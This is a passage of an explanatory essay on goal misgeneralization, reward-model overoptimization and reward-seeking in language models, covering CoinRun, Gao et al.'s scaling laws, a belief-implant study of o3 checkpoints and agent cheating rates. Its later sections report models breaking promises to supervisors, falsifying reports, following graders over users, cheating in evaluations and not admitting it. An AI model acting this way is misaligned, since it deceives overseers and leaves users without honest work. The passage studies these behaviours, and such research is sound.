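Retraining the last layer largely repaired the Waterbirds networks, but the orbit network still got the forces wrong after fine-tuning on about 9,000 systems with true forces. This failure and its poor map of the coordinates suggest that it had no usable representation of the force.

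Even when a quantity can be read from a network's internal values, the network may not use it. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, demonstrated this with a simulated cart that has to swing up and balance a pole. They gave a planning program a perfect record of the cart's state but added errors to its predictions of what would happen next. The program's performance fell even though the state remained perfectly readable. They also tested three kinds of trained agent on simple control tasks, and some earned high rewards even though their internal predictions were wrong within a few steps. They then removed the parts of one agent that had learned directly from reward, so that it had to plan with its predictions alone. Working from images, it performed much worse on two of the three tasks.

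Stronger evidence comes from changing an internal value and checking whether the output changes as it should. IAIFI, a US institute for AI and physics, describes a study that combined such tests with simpler correlations. The study found that transformers trained on oscillating systems compute the matrix exponential, a standard tool for working out how such systems evolve. So in at least some cases, networks trained only to predict arrive at a method physicists use.

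Networks can also be trained to predict the underlying state directly. In *Better World Models Can Lead to Better Post-Training Performance*, Gupta and Leslie (2025) trained transformers on Rubik's Cubes, some to predict the state of the cube as well as the next move. The state was easier to read from those networks, and they gained more from later reinforcement learning, especially on harder cubes. Liu and colleagues relied on reading out the force and did not repeat the fine-tuning test, so it is unknown whether their two-position network would use the force in a new task.

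## Language models trained to satisfy a grader

Vafa and colleagues trained their orbit network on paths that fitted two laws equally well. A similar ambiguity arises when two goals earn an agent the same reward throughout its training. The best-known case is an agent that ran past a coin to the end of a game level.

In the game CoinRun, a character starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent on 100,000 computer-generated levels (*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2021). The coin was the only source of reward and was at the right end of every level. When they tested the agent with the coin in random places, it still avoided obstacles, so only its goal was wrong.

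An agent like this still gets many coins by accident. *CoinRun* (2023) describes a repeat of the experiment. The trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels, and a script that only moved and jumped to the right got it in 55.50%. The agent's score is therefore almost no evidence that it was pursuing the coin.

The 100,000 levels had different layouts but the same coin position, so more levels like them would not have corrected the agent's behavior. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels (about 2,000), the agent missed far fewer coins in the test, and larger shares helped further. Shah and colleagues found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level learned to fetch them from any position.

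Other proxies were harder to remove. In a maze game, the agent had to find cheese that always lay in the top right corner. Langosco and colleagues then let the cheese appear anywhere in a region around that corner and enlarged the region in steps. The agent kept using the corner as a guide until the region was quite large. The number of exceptions needed to remove a proxy evidently depends on the game.

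Two parts of the same agent can also learn different proxies. The CoinRun agent had one component that chose its moves and another that estimated its future reward. The estimate was highest at the end wall, whether or not a coin was there. When the researchers made the wall permeable, the agent ran through all 114 times it reached the wall, leaving the spot where its estimated reward was highest.

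CoinRun was easy to fix because the reward was correct and the researchers only had to move the coin. Nobody can write down a correct reward for most of what people want from a language model.

### Optimising against a reward model

To teach a language model to give good answers, developers often show people pairs of answers and record which one they prefer. They train a second network, called a *reward model*, to predict these preferences, and then use its scores as the reward in training the language model. Like the cost label in the care-management software, the reward model is a stand-in for what its designers want. According to Goodhart's law, an adage from economics, a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

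Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how optimising a language model against a reward model affects the quality of its answers. Asking people to judge enough answers would have cost too much, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and treated its scores as the true quality of an answer. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used most of these to train smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against each smaller reward model and scored the results with the large one.

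The experiments used two optimisation methods. In *best-of-n* sampling, the language model writes *n* answers and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. In reinforcement learning, training adjusts the language model itself to produce high-scoring answers. In both cases, the true score first rose and then fell, while the small reward model's score kept rising.

The formulas for the true score use a distance *d*, which measures how far optimisation has moved the language model's answers from its original ones. It is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The true score, relative to the original model, is

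- *R* = *d*(*α* − *βd*) for best-of-*n* sampling
- *R* = *d*(*α* − *β* ln *d*) for reinforcement learning

The constant *α* describes how much each step away from the original model helps at first, and *β* describes how quickly that benefit wears off. Each method has its own values of *α* and *β*. For best-of-*n* sampling, the true score peaks at *d* = *α*/(2*β*), where it equals *α*²/(4*β*).

This example uses invented values of *α* = 1 and *β* = 0.25. The KL divergence for best-of-*n* sampling is ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, so we can work out how many answers each distance requires.

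| Distance *d* | Answers to choose from | True score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 6 | 0.75 |
| 2 | about 150 | 1.00 |
| 3 | about 22,000 | 0.75 |
| 4 | about 24 million | 0 |

Choosing the top-scoring answer works best with 150 candidates. With 22,000, it works no better than with six, and with 24 million, it works no better than taking the first answer. If a better reward model halved *β*, the peak would move to a distance of 4 and the best attainable score would double.

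Gao and colleagues chose their formula for best-of-*n* sampling after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits well for methods that train a language model directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model.

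One of the test questions asked what is full of holes but still holds water. When a small reward model chose from ten answers, it picked "A sponge". When it chose from 100, it picked an answer about a tornado, which it scored at 0.90, compared with 0.23 for the sponge. The large reward model scored the tornado answer much lower than the sponge (−0.34, compared with 0.48). When the small model chose from 30,000, it picked an answer about a pothole, which the large model scored at 0.55, higher than the sponge. Scores on single questions are noisy, so the curves average over many questions. But the large model, whose scores this experiment treated as "true", is also imperfect, since it preferred the pothole answer to the sponge.

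### Why the true score falls

Gao and colleagues suggest that the two constants reflect different errors in the reward model. Some errors are random. If they vary as much as the real quality of the answers does, about half of any gain in the reward model's score is real, and the other half comes from choosing answers that the model happened to overrate. Random errors reduce the benefit of optimisation, but they can't make the true score fall.

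The true score falls only if the reward model has learned a rule that works on ordinary answers and fails on unusual ones. Gao and colleagues give length as an example. If longer answers were always better in the comparisons that people judged, the reward model may learn that longer is always better. Optimisation then pushes the language model to write answers longer than any in the comparisons, where the rule no longer holds. A reward model can therefore be a wrong target partly because it learned the wrong feature, such as length instead of quality.

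### More comparisons and larger reward models

Reward models of every size were barely better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Beyond that point, more comparisons raised the true score and weakened the decline, but only if the comparisons were new. Four passes over the same comparisons did not raise the true score, while a single pass over four times as many raised it substantially.

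Larger reward models also helped. With the number of comparisons fixed at 90,000, *β* shrank smoothly as the reward model grew. Enlarging the language model made less difference, though Gao and colleagues compared only two sizes. The model with 6 billion parameters started with better answers than the one with 1.2 billion, and so gained less from optimisation, but the true scores of both peaked at almost the same distance.

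Later work suggests that the benefit grows very slowly with the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of people and found that the best attainable improvement grows roughly with √(ln *M*), where *M* is the number of comparisons. By that rule alone, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the improvement by about 40%, and doubling the improvement achieved with 600 would take about 130 billion.

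This is because optimisation resembles picking the best item from a random collection. The best of 1,000 random draws from a bell curve is only a little better than the best of 100, and each further tenfold increase adds less. *M* comparisons provide information about at most 2*M* answers, which limits how good the pick can be. Aouad and colleagues proved this limit for a simplified model. The limit also implies that developers should let the language model move further from its original answers as they collect more comparisons, with the KL divergence growing only as fast as ln *M*.

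The results support slow growth more strongly than they support an exact formula. In one set of results, √(ln *M*) explained 99.2% of the variation and ln *M* explained 99.0%. Aouad and colleagues also increased the number of comparisons by adding new prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so data size and variety increased together.

Developers can also collect new comparisons during training, because the language model's answers drift away from those the reward model learned from. Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting the training into *k* stages, and building a new reward model from fresh answers at each stage, would raise the final true score by *βd* ln *k*. They derived this result from simplifying assumptions and did not test it.

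Collecting more comparisons can't correct errors in people's judgements. If people prefer answers that merely look right, a reward model that predicts their preferences perfectly will reward answers for looking right.

### Models that reason about the grader

Training reinforced whatever scored well, so the language models in the 2022 experiments drifted toward high-scoring answers without needing to have learned that a reward model existed. A more capable model may have learned how developers train such systems, and it can infer what the grader probably rewards. It could then do well on many unfamiliar tasks by producing what it predicts would score well instead of what the user wants.

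A model that tries to satisfy its grader is reward-seeking, which is hard to detect because it usually leads to the same behaviour as an honest attempt at the task. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by the safety lab Apollo Research and OpenAI, describes a conflict test in which the researchers changed what a model believed about the grader and observed whether its behaviour changed to match.

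Stating the grader's preference in the prompt would have been simpler, but models may not believe it, or may recognise that they are being tested. In some trials with such prompts, models treated the stated preference as a trap, or reasoned that they should side with users because graders would reward that.

The researchers therefore fine-tuned models on invented documents, such as news articles, memos and academic papers, that all described the same fictional facts. Each set of about 4,600 documents described what a grader or another authority preferred, but never how AI models behaved, so that a model couldn't simply copy the behaviour.

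Every fine-tuned model learned about two authorities with opposite preferences. The documents used to train one copy of a model might describe a grader that prefers double quotation marks in computer code and users who prefer single ones, while the other copy's documents reversed these preferences. This contrast matters because a model that learns only about the grader may infer that users want the same thing and follow the grader's preferences in order to serve them. In preliminary trials with one authority at a time, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law favoured a certain coding style and inferred that the leadership did too.

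The measure of reward-seeking is the log-odds of double quotation marks in the first copy minus the log-odds in the second. A positive difference means the model follows the grader. Log-odds are useful here because a rate already near 0% or 100% can't move much further.

To check the method, the team trained three versions of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please a grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The test identified the right authority in nearly every comparison. The exception was the version trained to please users, which leaned slightly towards the grader on three of the four sets of tasks. The original model had already favoured the grader, and the extra training may not have fully reversed that.

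### Broken promises in o3

The main experiment used four checkpoints, or saved versions, from different stages of the reinforcement learning that produced OpenAI's o3. The training was for capabilities and included no safety training, so the checkpoints differ from the publicly released o3. The team fine-tuned 36 copies of each checkpoint, covering every pair of four authorities (the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and EU law) on each of three matters of coding style.

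Across 14 sets of coding tasks, later checkpoints followed the grader over other authorities more than early ones did. This increase was clear on two of the four main sets but smaller and less consistent on the other two. When two other authorities conflicted, such as users and EU law, the gap between how much the models followed each one changed comparatively little. If later checkpoints had merely become better at learning from documents, that gap should have grown too.

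Choices of coding style are harmless, so the team also tested honesty. In one task, the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain tool, but it can't finish its coding assignment without that tool. In one version of the documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. In the other, the grader rewarded honesty and the leadership wanted the task finished. The table shows how often the models broke the promise, with each figure based on about 300 attempts.

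| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

Changing the belief multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 at the early checkpoint and by about 68 at the late one. A second task, which pressures the model to falsify reports, showed the same pattern.

Before it read any documents, the late checkpoint broke its promise about 87% of the time, much as if it expected a grader that rewarded only results. Documents describing a grader that rewarded finishing the task therefore changed its behavior little, while documents describing a grader that rewarded honesty led it to keep its promise. That honesty isn't reassuring, because OpenAI's leadership supposedly wanted the task finished in that version, and the checkpoint mostly did what the grader rewarded in both.

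Training that rewards cheating makes the effect much stronger. Redwood Research, another safety group, had used reinforcement learning on two open models, producing versions that cheated on coding tests. On simple coding tasks, the average shift towards the grader's preferred style was 33 percentage points for the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 for the version that cheated. For Kimi K2.5, it rose from 2 points to 15. The documents did not mention the cheats these models had learned, so the models seem to have developed a broader tendency to do what the grader rewards.

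### How far the result can be trusted

The evidence that reward-seeking increases during training comes from a single run of one model family, and a simpler measure showed little difference between two of the o3 checkpoints. On tasks designed to bring out reward-seeking, the two checkpoints mentioned the grader in 30% to 32% of their written reasoning and acted to suit it in 39% to 42% of cases. Perhaps both thought about graders to a similar extent and the later one gave more weight to satisfying them, but the study doesn't establish this.

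Fine-tuning on millions of words of invented documents may also change more than the intended belief. Højmark and colleagues did not broadly compare the original and fine-tuned models on unrelated prompts. Both sets of honesty documents reduced promise-breaking at the early checkpoint, probably because they made honesty more prominent in general. This side effect doesn't explain why the gap between the two copies was much larger at the late checkpoint.

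Finding no reward-seeking would be harder to interpret than these positive results. The team had to revise its documents many times before the method worked reliably, and models sometimes failed to recall the documents during a task even when they could answer direct questions about them. A small gap could mean either that a model isn't seeking reward or that it didn't recall the documents. Future models might also detect the implanted belief and hide how they would otherwise act.

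Most of the tasks were short programming problems, far simpler than the long projects that developers now give to agents. Newer models show signs of the same tendency, though. Højmark and colleagues cite an Anthropic report on Claude Opus 4.8, in which a monitor of the model's internal activity found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even though neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning in those episodes mentioned grading.

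### Why there may be no coin to move

Moving the coin worked in CoinRun because it created levels in which running right earned no reward. Developers can't correct reward-seeking in the same way because the grader's score is the reward, so no training task can reward pleasing the grader less than doing what they intended.

| Training task | Doing what was intended earns | Pleasing the grader earns |
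|---|---|---|
| The grader is right | full reward | full reward |
| The grader is wrong | less | full reward |

However varied the tasks are, a model that predicts the grader correctly scores at least as well as one that does what its developers intended. Grader errors have the opposite effect from the exceptions in CoinRun, where moving the coin in 2% of levels taught the agent to pursue the coin. A grader that is wrong on 2% of tasks teaches the model to pursue the grader's approval.

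Better graders remove this advantage but leave a tie that training data can't settle. The outcome then depends on inductive bias, as it did for the network that saw stars and moons only in fixed corners. A reward-seeking model may guess wrongly what the grader will reward, and developers could exploit this weakness by making the grader hard to predict. However, Højmark and colleagues warn that training against a reward-seeker's bad behaviour may only correct its beliefs about what earns reward, and leave it seeking reward as much as before.

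More varied training might even encourage reward-seeking. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., December 2026) sets out a mathematical framework for why traits spread during reinforcement learning. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as reward-seeking.

Here is a simplified example that is not taken from their framework. Suppose a model has a habit that works on only one kind of task, and the habit starts out 10,000 times as common as the general strategy of working out what the grader wants. Each training update adds 1% to the weight of every strategy that succeeds on the task at hand. If all 1,200 updates use the same kind of task, both strategies grow equally and the habit stays 10,000 times as common. If the updates are divided equally among four kinds of task, each with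 its own such habit, each habit grows on only 300 updates while the general strategy grows on all 1,200, and the general strategy ends up about three quarters as common as each habit. With 20 kinds of task, it ends up more than eight times as common.

*Physics of RL*, an earlier post with a toy model of the same process, similarly found that sufficiently varied training could make reward-seeking dominant even when it was very rare at the start. A reader commented that this depends on whether what a model learns about reward in one environment carries over to others. The commenter also suggested that thinking about reward may help a model discover successful strategies faster, which would give reward-seeking a further advantage.

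Doing what the user asks is also a general strategy, and it works wherever the grader is right. Variety alone therefore gives reward-seeking no advantage over it, but the grader's mistakes do. In the same example, suppose that doing what the user asks fails to earn reward on 2% of updates. After 1,200 updates, reward-seeking has gained on it by a factor of 1.27. After 24,000, the factor is nearly 120. A small error rate in the grader can therefore have a large effect over a long training run, which would fit the increase that Højmark and colleagues measured in o3.

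### How often current agents cheat

Most tests of current models measure how often they cheat, which is easier to observe than whether their motive is reward-seeking. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) searched records of its cybersecurity tests for attempts to go beyond the scope of a task or break its rules. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model examined had attempted to cheat. According to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Every Frontier Model Cheated* (2026), the AISI report dates from July 2026 and covers five models with 475 runs each.

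AISI saw no clear trend in cheating as models became more capable. It concluded that the details of how developers train a model, including alignment training, substantially affect its cheating. With only five models, though, a moderate trend in either direction could easily go unnoticed. Even if capability had nothing to do with cheating, ranking the models by each would produce the same order, or orders that differ by one swap between neighbours, about 4% of the time, so a trend would have to be almost perfect to stand out.

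AISI's figures are also lower bounds, because it used another language model to find the attempts and that monitor may have missed some. When asked, the models didn't reliably admit to cheating, and they described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't discuss the cheating. Some of this may be misunderstanding of the rules, so AISI uses the word "cheating" without implying an intention to deceive.

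Clearer rules reduce cheating. In *Every Model Cheats*, a study from the security company Dreadnode, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions. With the ordinary instructions, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average but solved only 26.1% without cheating. The strictest instructions, which listed forbidden actions and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, reduced the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%.

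Four models cheated more after a warning, but each model attempted each task only once per set of instructions, so chance could explain small increases. The overall drop in cheating is too large to be due to chance. It might have happened because many models had misunderstood what was allowed, or because they responded to the threat of a failing grade. The strictest instructions both clarified the rules and added that threat, so the result doesn't show which explanation is right.

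In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan published cheating rates for 20 models on everyday agent tasks outside cybersecurity. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the share of runs in which each agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026) adds in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that the scenarios cover 11 environments and that Gray Swan ran each variant five times. The table shows eight of the models. The figures for the two Claude models and Grok come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

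| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Small differences in this table mean little. A model would score 0.8% if it cheated in a fifth of its runs on one scenario and never on the other 24. The large differences are informative and fit AISI's view that training matters. OpenAI and Anthropic made the seven models with the lowest rates, while the three Google models range from 8.0% to 62.8%. The developers don't publish how large these models are or how much training they received, so the table can't show the effect of either.

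The rates may also be changing quickly. Højmark and colleagues note that in June 2026 the evaluator METR found a higher rate of cheating in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. Five months later, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 models had some of the lowest rates in Gray Swan's ranking. METR and Gray Swan used different tasks, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

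### Two readings of a low rate

A model with a low cheating rate may have learned to do the task as its users intend, or it may have learned what evaluators check and behave well when it expects a check. Both would have cheating rates close to zero on a test they recognise as a test, so a low rate gives little reason to prefer either explanation.

For example, the late o3 checkpoint's 9% rate of broken promises would look respectable in a ranking, but it depended on the belief that the grader rewarded honesty.

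The design of Gray Swan's test favours the more hopeful reading of its results. The company keeps its test items private, so models are unlikely to have memorised them, as they can with public benchmarks. The scenarios are also varied, and a model has to guess what each one checks. Højmark and colleagues point out that current models sometimes guess wrongly about graders. A model that behaved well only when it expected a check would probably slip up in some of the 25 scenarios, and GPT-6.2 Astra hardly ever did. This argument is weaker if the checks are easy to spot, because a model can recognise that it is in a test even if it has never seen the items.

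Under either reading, a low cheating rate is useful to someone who uses an agent on work that resembles the tests, as long as the agent expects its work to be checked. The readings differ most for work that nobody can check properly, such as long research projects. An agent that had learned only to satisfy checks would have no reason to do that work well. To tell the two readings apart, evaluators would have to change what a model believes about the checks and see whether its cheating rate stays low. Højmark and colleagues did this with checkpoints of o3 and two open models, but not with GPT-6.2 Astra or the other recent models at the top of Gray Swan's ranking.
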